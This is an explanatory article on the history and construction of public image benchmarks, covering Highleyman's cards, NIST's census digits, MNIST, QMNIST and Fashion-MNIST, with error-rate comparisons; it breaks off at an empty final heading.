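# MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and other public image benchmarks, and how they have shaped neural-network research

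## What a benchmark dataset is and where the practice came from

MNIST is a free collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled with its digit, from 0 to 9. Fashion-MNIST, a 2017 collection in the same format, contains pictures of clothing. For decades researchers have tested neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights) on collections like these, and the scores have influenced which methods the field adopted. A benchmark is a collection that a research community uses in this way, with an agreed task and score.

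Using MNIST takes little work. A researcher downloads the files and loads each image as 784 numbers, one for the grey level of each point in a 28-by-28 grid. A program then trains on 60,000 of the images. It predicts an image's label, compares the prediction with the true label and adjusts its weights to make the same mistake less likely. The researcher runs the trained program, or model, on the other 10,000 images, which were not used in training, and compares the number of errors with published results.

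MNIST has a training set of 60,000 images and a test set of 10,000. The error rate is the share of test images that a model labels wrongly, and accuracy is the share it labels correctly, so a model that misreads 95 of the 10,000 digits has an error rate of 0.95% and an accuracy of 99.05%. A leaderboard is a public list of methods ordered by score. Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers who made MNIST, kept one on his website for several years, and the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reproduces it as it stood in February 1999.

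The worst entry, at 12.0% error, was a linear classifier, which gives every pixel a fixed weight for each digit, adds up the weighted grey levels and picks the digit with the highest total. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next, and one with 300 units in its middle layer reached 4.7%. A support vector machine, which is not a neural network, separates classes by the widest possible margin, and one of these reached 1.1%. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over every part of an image, so it can detect a stroke anywhere. LeCun's convolutional network, LeNet-5, had an error rate of 0.95%, or 0.8% with distorted copies of the training images added. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes in 10,000.

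Two other benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, appear alongside MNIST throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean the dataset from a 2012 competition, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Highleyman's punch cards

The practice grew out of work on machines that read text. In the 1950s, people usually had to copy printed records by hand to get them into a computer. In the National Bureau of Standards survey *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961), Mary Elizabeth Stevens expected reading machines to save labour and reduce copying errors, and traced the first optical reader in regular production use to Reader's Digest in 1955. The commercial machines of the time could read a few selected typefaces in good condition. Handwriting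 was still a research problem, and each laboratory worked on it with characters it had gathered itself.

That made the results hard to compare. Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, a history of the period, describes programs that did well on one set of characters and badly on another. Error rates depended as much on how a group had collected, digitised and stored its samples as on its method. Most projects served a particular customer with one kind of form, and few had money for common standards.

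A method from the Sandia Corporation in Albuquerque became the test case. *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine* (Bledsoe and Browning, 1959) projected each character onto a grid of 10 by 15 photocells and grouped the 150 cells at random into 75 pairs. Each pair has four possible states, because each cell is either dark or light. To learn from an example of an A, the program recorded the state of each pair. To read an unknown character, it counted, for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, how many pairs were in a state it had recorded for that character, and chose the one with the highest count. The program got 78.4% of hand-printed characters right, averaged over five random pairings, and 32% of characters in handwritten script.

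At Bell Labs in New Jersey, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky wanted to compare such methods before anyone built hardware for them. *Document Systems Analysis* (Nagy, 2010), a short history of test data for document reading, records that they presented their scheme at a computer conference in San Francisco in March 1959. Fifty people each wrote the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, for a total of 1,800 characters, and a purpose-built scanner converted each character to a 12-by-12 grid of black and white points on punch cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that the Sandia method was 19.6% accurate when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on these cards. Random guessing among the 36 characters would be about 3% accurate.

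Woody Bledsoe thought the figure suspiciously low and asked for the data, and Highleyman posted him the cards. Bledsoe then trained the method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten, so the program had to read the handwriting of people whose characters it had not been trained on. Hardt and Recht, as well as Orr and Kang, think this may be the first recorded split into a training set and a test set. In Bledsoe's method, an image that the program had already learned always scored the full 75, so a test on the training characters would have measured little more than memorization.

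After some tuning, Bledsoe got about 40% of the test characters right, twice the accuracy Highleyman and Kamentsky had found and half of what the Sandia paper had reported. He attributed the poor result to the small size of the collection and suggested that good performance might need a thousand alphabets. The published figures do not show how much of the remaining gap came from too few examples and how much from coarser scans or harder handwriting.

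Other groups took up the cards. C. K. Chow at the Burroughs Corporation used Bledsoe's split and made fewer mistakes. John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at the Stanford Research Institute did better again with a program that looked for edges in different parts of the image, and they also asked people to read the characters. Collected from Hardt and Recht and from Orr and Kang, the results form something close to a leaderboard:

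| Who ran the test | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highleyman and Kamentsky | Bledsoe and Browning's random pairs | 80.4% |
| Bledsoe | The same method, tuned | about 60% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart | Label of the most similar training character | 47.5% |
| Chow | Statistical decision theory | 41.7% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart | Edge detectors and a piecewise linear classifier | 31.7% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart | Human readers, in an informal trial | 15.7% |

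The rows are only roughly comparable, since the division into 40 and 10 writers began with Bledsoe. Still, the last row shows that people misread about one character in six, so much of the difficulty lay in the cards. No laboratory could have learned this from its error rate alone. Munson, Duda and Hart concluded that the scans needed at least 20 by 20 points, and ideally about 30 by 30, and that each class needed hundreds or thousands of samples. MNIST, which came some thirty years later, fits that description, with 28-by-28 images and thousands of examples of each digit.

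In 1963 Highleyman, who had by then left pattern recognition, offered a copy of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and said that a proper one would need more thought. Orr and Kang credit the data with forming a community of researchers who could experiment separately and still compare results. That credit seems generous for the 1960s, since Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies ever went out, and by Mendon-Plasek's account Munson was still warning in 1968 that researchers could not sensibly compare error rates between projects. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes benchmarks as dormant through the 1970s.

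### Speech tasks for a sceptical funder

Benchmarks came back in the 1980s because DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, needed them. In the 1960s it had paid for ambitious artificial-intelligence projects with few conditions attached. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how, in 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, gave a group of students a summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers did not deliver on promises of that kind, and the funding stopped. By the mid-1980s, DARPA's programme managers could tell whether a project was making progress only by asking the people who ran it.

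Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, restarted funding for speech recognition in 1986 under an arrangement now known as the common task framework. Every group worked on the same precisely defined task with the same data and was judged by a numerical metric fixed in advance, which let funders chart progress. The tests were run by the National Bureau of Standards, which had no stake in the outcome and was renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988.

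One product of the programme was TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 spoken sentences, ten from each of 630 people, first released on CD-ROM in December 1988. It came with fixed training and test sets. Its makers documented the speakers carefully, which makes the limits of a TIMIT score easy to see. Most speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white.

Researchers disliked the testing at first. Orr and Kang quote one complaint that it was like "being in first grade again". But groups that had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because they could compute their own scores and improve them in small steps. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA money. Many people now credit Wayne's programme with the rapid progress in speech recognition that followed, though Wayne co-wrote one of the histories that do so.

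### The UCI repository

DARPA's arrangement needed a sponsor and a referee, and most machine-learning researchers in the 1980s had neither. To learn whether a new algorithm beat an old one, a doctoral student first had to find data on which someone had already run the old one. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), faced this problem when he wanted to compare his nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new case by its most similar known cases, with the decision trees that Ross Quinlan had made popular. According to Hardt and Recht, Aha found it ridiculous that the field had no shared store of data, and in 1987 he set one up that let anyone copy files over the internet.

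He used a plain table with one row per case and one column per attribute. Pat Langley, a machine-learning researcher who watched it happen, attributes the quick adoption to ease of use and to the chance to compare results with earlier findings on the same tasks. Authors scored their own models and reported the numbers in their papers, with no neutral tester.

At a workshop during the field's main conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta complained that the repository let people publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms that improved scores only slightly. Aha, who had helped organise the workshop, later recalled that such complaints had become popular by then. The repository has nonetheless grown to more than 500 datasets, mostly tables, and researchers still use many of the early ones. According to Hardt and Recht, MNIST's makers released it partly to give the field an equally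 convenient image benchmark.

### Four parts and one rule

Freiesleben and Zezulka break a benchmark of this kind into four parts: a task, a standard dataset already split into training and test sets, a score, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by that score. For MNIST, the task is to name the digit in a small greyscale image, and the score is accuracy. Highleyman's cards had a task and a score, and Bledsoe later split them into training and test sets, but they never had a leaderboard. In DARPA's programme, a referee ran the comparison.

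Each of the four parts could have been chosen differently. MNIST's accuracy score, for instance, treats every mistake as equally bad. Chow had proposed in 1957 to weight errors by their consequences, since misreading a 4 as an asterisk may do less damage than misreading it as a 9. Beyond the four parts, the definition that Orr and Kang adopt requires a community to take up the dataset as its shared way to compare methods, and communities do so largely out of habit and convenience.

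In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) writes that "Anything goes on the training set"; models are then ranked by their scores on the test set. Competitors may use any method, including one that nobody can explain, because the test score is calculated the same way however the model was built. This freedom suited neural networks, for which theory offered few useful guarantees.

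The rule has a statistical justification. If a model misreads a proportion *p* of all digits of a certain kind, its error rate on *n* test images drawn at random from those digits will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true error rate of 1% and MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is a tenth of a percentage point, or ten images. The 1999 scores of the support vector machine and of LeNet-5 without distortions were only fifteen images apart. On Bledsoe's 360 test characters, an error rate like Chow's is uncertain by about two and a half percentage points.

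The calculation assumes that the test images are a random sample of the digits in question and that nobody used them to choose the model. Repeated testing can inflate scores, so textbooks advise researchers not to use the test set until the end of a project, but MNIST's makers published their test images and labels on a public website.

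## How MNIST was made from census workers' and pupils' handwriting

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made MNIST at AT&T Bell Laboratories from handwriting that the US government had collected to test reading machines for the census. Their laboratory had already worked with two other collections of digits, and the problems it had with them explain much about the form MNIST took.

### Digits from the Buffalo post office

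The laboratory's first set had only 1,200 digits. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of methods by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, says that twelve friends of the researchers each wrote every digit ten times, one to a box. Programs trained on six writers' digits soon read the other six writers' digits with better than 99% accuracy, and the laboratory dropped the set as too easy.

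The next digits came from ZIP codes (US postal codes) on mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues used 9,298 of them in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. They shrank each digit to a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels, then trained on 7,291 and tested on 2,007. Contractors for the US Postal Service had found the ZIP codes and cut them into single digits. Separating the digits is hard to automate because neighbouring digits can touch and some digits, especially 5s, break into pieces. If the upright of a 7 is separated from the rest, it looks like a 1 but is still labelled 7.

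The convolutional network in that paper misread 3.4% of a test set that also included 700 printed digits. All its mistakes were on handwritten digits, of which it misread about 4.6%. Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of the mistakes to bad segmentation and another quarter to wrong labels, so a better network could have removed only a small part of the error.

The laboratory later removed the worst-cut digits from the training set, which may be why the 1995 comparison lists 7,064 training digits and the earlier paper lists 7,291. It left the damaged digits in the test set to stay objective. The test set was also small, with 2,007 digits, so a program with a 3% error rate would make about 60 mistakes, give or take about eight by chance. The Postal Service asked the laboratory not to share the separated digits. Other groups received whole ZIP codes and cut them up themselves, often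 by hand, so laboratories still had no common test.

### Forms for the census

The US Census Bureau had heard for almost thirty years that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s, it asked NIST, the standards agency that judged DARPA's speech tests, to help it check such claims (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*).

NIST collected handwriting on a one-page form with boxes, into which writers copied 130 printed digits (13 of each), the alphabet in capitals and in lower case, and the preamble to the US Constitution. During the 1990 census, 2,100 of the Census Bureau's 3,400 permanent field employees returned the form. For a separate test set, NIST had 500 mathematics and science students at a Maryland high school fill it in as a short class exercise.

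*Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) describes how a program cut each field on the census forms into separate characters and labelled them by their order, so the third piece from a field took the third character of the printed text as its label. The program could not separate characters that touched. It cut 11.2% of the characters wrongly, and a wrong cut could also misalign the labels with the characters. One laboratory worker then spent about six months checking every character and correcting or discarding the bad ones.

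NIST had no time to repeat that for the students' forms. By then it had its own recognition program, which identified about 90% of characters correctly, and it used the program's output as provisional labels. A checker saw up to 1,024 characters with the same provisional label on one screen and marked those that did not belong. Someone then reviewed the marked characters one at a time and relabelled or rejected them.

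This was much faster, but it biased the labels. On a screen full of 4s, a checker may accept a doubtful 9 as a 4, even if they would call it a 9 on its own. Some shapes are ambiguous to anyone, and Wilkinson, Garris and Geist drew four that together could represent all ten digits. They concluded that an error rate on single characters means little until people have been tested on the same characters. In one such test, a person labelled the first 10,000 of the students' digits without seeing the answers, at about two a second, and got 1.57% wrong.

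### The 1992 competition

In the spring of 1992, NIST and the Census Bureau ran a competition on the two sets. NIST sent each participant a disc of more than 300,000 labelled characters from the census employees, which they could use for training, and later a disc of the students' characters without labels. Twenty-six organisations ran the test on more than 45 systems, with nobody supervising them, and returned their answers for NIST to score.

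Many groups had tested their programs on census digits they had held back, and had seen error rates below 1%. LeCun and colleagues write that the same programs did "much worse" on the students' digits. In the conference report, error rates on digits ranged from 1.56%, for a company called OCR Systems, to 20.72%. About half of the systems were below 5% and about a quarter were above 10%, so the figure of about 10% that some accounts give for the competition describes the weaker entries. AT&T's four systems had error rates between 3.2% and 4.8%.

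This kind of difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift. After the competition, Patrick Grother of NIST measured it directly, using a method one participant had suggested. He took 500 writers from each group, trained a simple classifier on 450 of them at a time, and tested it on blocks of 50 writers from the same group or the other.

| Trained on digits by | Error on census employees' digits | Error on students' digits |
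|---|---|---|
| Census employees | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The classifier trained on the census employees' digits made four times as many mistakes on the students' digits as on the employees', while the one trained on the students' digits did about equally well on both. The students' digits seem to include most of the shapes in the census set, along with many that it lacks.

Wilkinson and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap in the conference report. The employees who returned a form were presumably more motivated than the 1,300 who did not, while the students had to take part. Students also wrote far more 7s with a bar through the stem, as is common in Europe. Kodak entered the same system twice, with and without crossed 7s added to its training data, and the addition reduced its error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%. Since Kodak changed nothing else, this is the clearest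 evidence for any of the explanations, but crossed 7s account for a small part of the gap.

The program that cut digits out of the forms may also have made the census set easier. NIST used an older version for the census forms than for the students' forms. Out of a possible 65,000 digits on 500 forms, the old version yielded 53,449 usable ones and the new version 58,646. If the joined and overlapping digits that the old version lost were also hard to read, then the census set was easy partly because they were missing. Grother did not think he had proved that the writers caused the difference. With letters, unlike digits, a program trained on census workers' writing and tested on students' did about as well as one trained on students' writing and tested on census workers'. This counts somewhat against the idea that students simply wrote worse.

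### Mixing the two groups

LeCun and colleagues accepted that a distribution shift like this one can occur in practice, but objected that it made their methods unusable. This was because they adjusted the capacity of each classifier, roughly the number of weights it can set freely, to suit the amount and complexity of the training data, which works only if the test data are of the same kind. LeCun and Cortes wrote more generally, on the web page where they published the data (*The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*), that sensible conclusions from an experiment should not depend on which samples are in the training set and which are in the test set.

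So they, with Burges, who had sat on the committee that organised the competition, divided NIST's digits again. The M in MNIST stands for "modified". They proceeded as follows:

1. NIST had scrambled the students' digits but had also supplied a number for each writer. The three researchers used the numbers to sort the digits by writer.
2. They put the digits of the first 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, which gave nearly 30,000 digits in each.
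3. They filled up the training set with census employees' digits, starting from the first in NIST's file, until it had 60,000.
4. They filled up the test set in the same way, starting from digit number 35,000 in the census file, until it too had 60,000.

No writer appears in both the training and test sets, a precaution Bledsoe had also taken with Highleyman's cards. The MNIST page says the training set has about 250 writers, but that figure can only refer to the students. Wagstaff (2025) counts 539 in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, which leaves 289 census employees.

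The researchers then used and published only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, guess that testing on all 60,000 was annoyingly slow on the computers of the time. Léon Bottou, a colleague of LeCun's who co-wrote the first paper to use the dataset, remembers that it was ready when he joined the work in the summer of 1994. The public release came in 1998.

Mixing the groups did what MNIST's makers wanted, but it removed the most instructive feature of NIST's competition, a test on a different group of writers. An MNIST score estimates how well a program reads new writers from the same two groups, in the same proportions. It doesn't measure how well the program would read a third group, and the competition had just shown how large that difference could be. NIST's one piece of advice to buyers of reading machines had been to test any system on their own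 data.

### From a scanned character to 784 numbers

In NIST's files, each digit is an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and every pixel is either black or white. The MNIST program shrank the digit until it just fitted a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions so that a 1 stayed narrow. Each new pixel covers a patch of old ones, and its grey level depends on how much ink the patch contains, from 0 for blank paper to 255 for solid ink. This smoothing, known as anti-aliasing, is why MNIST is grey although its source is black and white.

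The program then placed the small image in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels so that the digit's centre of mass fell in the middle. The centre of mass is the average row and column position of the pixels, weighted by their grey levels. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so its centre of mass lies above the middle of its outline and the digit sits a little low in the frame.

Cortes had first prepared the digits differently, centring the smallest rectangle that enclosed each one. On the MNIST page, LeCun and Cortes say that some methods, including support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, make fewer errors on digits centred that way, and they ask anyone who re-centres the digits to report it. The published version therefore puts those methods at a slight disadvantage.

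### Rebuilding a lost procedure

By the 2010s, the program that had made the images was lost, along with the record of which writer produced which digit and the other 50,000 test digits. A two-paragraph description of the procedure survived. Chhavi Yadav of New York University and Bottou, who had moved to Facebook's AI laboratory, set out to recreate the procedure from the raw material, which NIST still distributes. NIST's full collection, Special Database 19, holds forms from 3,600 writers and about 810,000 images of single characters.

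The description specified which digits to select but was vague about how to process them. It did not mention how to crop the 128-by-128 image, what to do with specks of ink that were not part of the digit, or how to round the position of the centre of mass. Yadav and Bottou had one useful clue, an unusual resizing routine in old Bell Laboratories code that computes exactly how much each old pixel overlaps each new one. Programs behaved much the same on the images from their first attempt as on MNIST, but Yadav and Bottou could not reliably match those images to the originals. Many 0s look alike and can be distinguished only by the faint grey pixels along their edges.

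They first paired extreme cases. The lightest 0 in their set, for example, had to correspond to the lightest 0 in MNIST, and they adjusted the centring and resizing until the grey edges of the two agreed. To match the whole set, they measured the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, trying small shifts of one image against the other to find the best fit. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists with the smallest total distance, to match their 60,000 training images with MNIST's. They studied the worst pairs, worked out what the original program must have done differently, corrected their own and ran the matching again. Yadav and Bottou admit that this "seemingly pointless quest" was addictive and helped them put off supposedly urgent work.

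They called the result QMNIST. Half of its training images are within a distance of 8.7 of their MNIST originals, on a scale where changing a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 255. No pixel differs by more than 3 grey levels out of 255 in any pair. In 147 of the 60,000 pairs, one image is shifted by one pixel relative to the other. Yadav and Bottou tuned the procedure on training images only, so the published test images gave them an independent check. A version of LeNet-5 trained on MNIST had an error rate of 0.82% on the original test images and 0.81% on the rebuilt ones.

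The matching also settled some contradictions in the older accounts. The MNIST page and several early papers put the number of students' digits at 58,527, but Yadav and Bottou counted 58,646 in NIST's files, the same number as in the 1992 conference report. The two-paragraph recipe had produced one 0 too many, a duplicate that MNIST's makers had found and removed. Yadav and Bottou also reject the names on the MNIST page, which calls the students' set "SD-1" and the census set "SD-3". NIST's reports support them on the students' set, which NIST issued as Test Data 1; Special Database 1 consists of the census employees' forms. NIST did issue the census characters as Special Database 3. Where the versions differ, Yadav and Bottou's account is more reliable because they traced the published digits one by one to their originals.

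### What the reconstruction found

The largest gain was the 50,000 test digits that nobody outside Bell Laboratories had ever used. Yadav and Bottou used them to check whether decades of testing on the published 10,000 had made error rates misleadingly low, and found slightly higher error rates on the new digits.

The 10,000 published test images are an odd sample of the full 60,000. The first 5,001 appear to be a random selection of digits by the 250 students in the test set. The other 4,999 are consecutive digits from NIST's census file. Only 48 employees wrote them, about a hundred digits each. Wagstaff's count of writers implies that the full test set included about 285 employees, so the published part covers about a sixth of them. Digits by the same writer are not independent samples, so the usual margin of error does not strictly apply.

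Yadav and Bottou are not much worried by this, because the census digits are so clean that programs rarely misread them. But the score then depends largely on the students' half. If nearly all of a network's mistakes fall there, an error rate of 0.8% on the whole test set means nearly 1.6% on the students' digits. On the MNIST page, LeCun and Cortes mistakenly wrote that the first 5,000 test images were the census employees' and the easier ones. A researcher who relied on this and tested a model on only the first half would have used the students' harder digits.

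In the training set, the problem is the order of the images. The first 58,100 alternate between students' digits, in random order, and census employees' digits, which follow the order of NIST's file and so are grouped by writer. An employee supplied a little over a hundred digits on average, so a typical employee wrote every second image for a stretch of about two hundred. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of images, adjusting their weights after each batch. If the batches follow the order of the file, about half of a typical batch comes from one writer, and each adjustment is biased towards that person's handwriting. Yadav and Bottou advise researchers to shuffle the training set first.

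Yadav and Bottou also found that a rounding mistake had left the average MNIST digit slightly off centre. The middle of a 28-by-28 frame lies on the line between the 14th and 15th pixels, but the average digit's centre of mass is half a pixel away from that point. A network they trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the standard test images, because networks learn where the strokes usually fall, including the offset. Anyone who prepares new digits by following the published recipe correctly, and gives them to a network trained on MNIST, will presumably see a similar drop in performance.

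The old program also left fainter traces. Thick strokes have a weak repeating pattern, which Yadav and Bottou traced to a factor of 0.99 that is still in the resizing code. MNIST also has far more pixels at grey level 128 than their reconstruction does, and fewer at 255. They could not think of a simple program that would cause this.

Because QMNIST records who wrote each digit, researchers can assemble whole numbers in one person's handwriting. Wagstaff built 10,000 artificial ZIP codes, each from the digits of a single test writer, and ran ordinary MNIST classifiers on them one digit at a time. A small convolutional network that misread 0.83% of MNIST's test digits got 2.99% of the ZIP codes wrong, since one misread digit makes the whole code wrong. About half of its wrong answers were other valid ZIP codes, which a check against the list of codes in use would not catch. A support vector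 machine's error rate rose from 2.07% on single digits to 7.00% on ZIP codes. It misread about 1% of the codes in one part of Massachusetts and about 13% of those in Puerto Rico.

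## Fashion-MNIST and other replacements for MNIST

By 2017, the usual complaint about MNIST was that it had become too easy, with very different methods all scoring so close to 100% that the scores no longer showed which method was better.

The first 30 entries on Papers With Code 2's archived leaderboard, *Image Classification on MNIST*, have error rates between 0.13% and 0.40%, a range of 27 images out of 10,000. They include ordinary convolutional networks, large committees of networks that vote, and networks built on differential equations. Only eight images separate second place from tenth, and a method that makes 20 mistakes would typically make four or five more or fewer on another sample of 10,000 digits.

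The highest published score on MNIST is 99.91%, or nine mistakes on the 10,000 test images. An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, trained 90 convolutional networks on randomly shifted and rotated copies of the digits and had groups of nine vote on each image. Groups drawn at random averaged 99.81%, or 19 mistakes. An and colleagues reached nine mistakes by picking the networks that had done best on the test images and reporting the best combination of those, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the group would read new digits. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, still gives 99.91% as the best published result. Freiesleben and Zezulka give 99.87%, which matches the first entry on the archived leaderboard, but that leaderboard omits An and colleagues'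 result.

At this level, a technique corrects only a few more images. An and colleagues found that shifting and rotating the training images reduced mistakes by about eight per network on average. Hajnal cites an estimate of 0.2% for human error, or about 20 images. Some of the remaining errors involve digits that are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

### What one pixel can tell

Fashion-MNIST came from the research group of Zalando, a German online clothing retailer. On the project's page, *Fashion-MNIST*, the group gives three reasons for replacing MNIST: it is too easy, researchers overuse it, and it cannot represent modern computer vision. To show that MNIST is too easy, the group cites scores of 99.7% for convolutional networks and 97% for older methods, and adds that one pixel is enough to distinguish most pairs of digits "pretty well".

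The claim about pixels goes back to *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (2017), a script that David Robinson posted under the name dgrtwo. It measures how well each pixel's grey level alone separates the images of one digit from those of another. The script uses one image in twenty and only the digits 0 to 4, so it covers ten of the 45 possible pairs and leaves out most of the hard ones, such as 3 and 5 or 4 and 9.

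The blog post *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) describes a test of how well a single pixel can separate two classes. For each of the 45 pairs, the best pixel was chosen using the training images and then tried on the test images, where guessing would be right half the time. This reached 90% accuracy for 15 pairs of digits. Accuracy was 99% for 0 and 1, but only 76% for 3 and 5.

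On Fashion-MNIST, a single well-chosen pixel could distinguish 33 pairs of classes with at least 90% accuracy, more than twice as many pairs as on MNIST. One pixel is often enough because shoes and bags fill different parts of the frame from coats and dresses. The one-pixel test therefore gives no reason to prefer Fashion-MNIST to MNIST. Fashion-MNIST is harder because a few pairs of its classes look very much alike. On the worst pair, coats and shirts, the best single pixel was right only 67% of the time.

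Hajnal's test is better evidence that pairs of digits are easy to tell apart. Hajnal asked whether any weighted sum of the 784 grey levels, compared with a threshold, could separate every training image of one digit from every training image of another. A solver can answer this exactly. Such a rule exists for 38 of the 45 pairs, and adding the test images changed none of the answers. The seven exceptions are 2 and 3, 2 and 8, 3 and 5, 3 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9.

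No MNIST digit can be separated from all nine others at once by a linear boundary. Even a rule that fits the training images perfectly may misread new ones. Both facts help explain why linear classifiers still make many mistakes on MNIST.

### How Zalando made the images

Han Xiao, a researcher at Zalando, recalls how Fashion-MNIST began in a post from a year after its release (Xiao, 2018, *Fashion MNIST Year In Review*). His manager, Roland Vollgraf, had asked him to try out generative networks, which produce new images resembling their training images. Xiao tested his on MNIST and soon got bored, because the output looked equally good however simple or complex the model was. He decided to use product photographs instead. Writing new code to load them seemed like too much trouble, so he converted them to MNIST's file format.

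Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, describe the finished procedure. Professional photographers take several pictures of each product on Zalando's website, against a light grey background, and the company stores each picture in several sizes. The researchers took the front view of 70,000 different products for men, women and children, in the thumbnail size of 51 by 73 pixels. They left out white products, which hardly stand out from the background. A program then processed each thumbnail in seven steps:

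1. It converted the picture to the PNG format.
2. It trimmed any edges whose colour was within 5% of that of the corner pixels.
3. It shrank the longer side to 28 pixels by skipping some of the rows and columns.
4. It sharpened the picture, mostly near outlines.
5. It extended the shorter side to 28 pixels and centred the product.
6. It inverted the brightness, so that the pale background became dark.
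7. It converted the result to 256 levels of grey.

The sixth step gives the pictures the same look as MNIST, where blank paper has the value 0. Other steps differ from MNIST's procedure. MNIST's program averaged the ink over small patches, while Zalando's dropped whole rows and columns, which can remove thin details such as a zip or a row of buttons. The third step also discards a product's size, so a sandal can come out as large as a coat.

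Fashion-MNIST's labels come from Zalando's existing "silhouette codes". The company's fashion experts give each product one code, and a separate team checks it. Xiao and colleagues used ten of these categories: T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. Each has 7,000 images, which they split at random into 6,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classes are therefore exactly equal in size, unlike MNIST's.

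An expert at Zalando could see the product's other photographs, in colour and at full size, but a program receives only 784 greyscale pixel values. In some cases the thumbnail probably does not contain enough information to recover the label.

### Changing only the download address

Xiao and colleagues thought researchers liked MNIST because it was small and every major machine-learning library included code to load it. They therefore gave Fashion-MNIST the same image size, number of classes, split into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and file format. A researcher with a working MNIST program needs to change only the data's download address.

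EMNIST, released by other researchers earlier in 2017, did not meet this aim. It adds handwritten capital and lower-case letters to the digits. A network usually has one output unit for each class, so a network built for ten digits needs a new last layer to classify 26 letters, and the loading code must change too. Xiao and colleagues objected to this extra work, not to how hard the letters were to read.

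Fashion-MNIST is fully compatible with MNIST, so a program given the wrong dataset will run without any error message. Zalando Research warns users of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, to check that the Fashion-MNIST files are in the right folder. If they are missing, the older loading code downloads the original digits, and the program trains on those.

### The same methods on digits and clothing

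Xiao and colleagues compared MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by testing many standard methods, but no deep networks, on both. They ran each method five times, reshuffling the training images each time, and averaged the test accuracy.

One of the best classifiers was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, under which the similarity of two images falls smoothly as the distance between them grows. Its accuracy was 0.973 on MNIST and 0.897 on Fashion-MNIST, so it made about 3.8 times as many errors on the clothes as on the digits.

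Agarap (2017), in *An Architecture Combining Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) and Support Vector Machine (SVM)*, tested two small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks were identical except for the last step, which was softmax (the usual function for turning scores into probabilities) in one and a support vector machine in the other. The table combines Agarap's results with some from Xiao and colleagues.

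| Method | Error on MNIST | Error on Fashion-MNIST | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, softmax (Agarap) | 0.77% | 8.14% | 10.6 |
| Convolutional network, support vector machine at the end (Agarap) | 0.96% | 9.28% | 9.7 |
| Support vector machine, polynomial kernel | 2.2% | 11.0% | 5.0 |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 2.7% | 10.3% | 3.8 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 7.1% | 16.1% | 2.3 |
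| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 10.2% | 32.2% | 3.2 |
| Decision tree, at most 10 levels | 12.7% | 20.2% | 1.6 |

On both datasets, convolutional networks do best, followed by support vector machines with polynomial and RBF kernels, then the linear support vector machine. Methods with similar results sometimes swap order. The polynomial kernel classifies 50 more images correctly than the RBF kernel on the digits and 70 fewer on the clothes, though chance could explain much of the second gap. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, does better than a multilayer perceptron on the clothes (0.880 against 0.871) and worse on the digits.

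Fashion-MNIST also separates good methods more widely, which was the reason for making it. Agarap's two networks differ by 19 test images on MNIST and by 114 on Fashion-MNIST. Chance variation grows with the number of errors, so the larger gap isn't six times as informative. The sampling error for a network at this level is about nine images on MNIST and 28 on Fashion-MNIST. The gap is therefore about twice the sampling error on MNIST and four times on Fashion-MNIST. That is a real improvement, although Agarap reports only one score for each network, and a second training run could change either.

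### The best score on clothing

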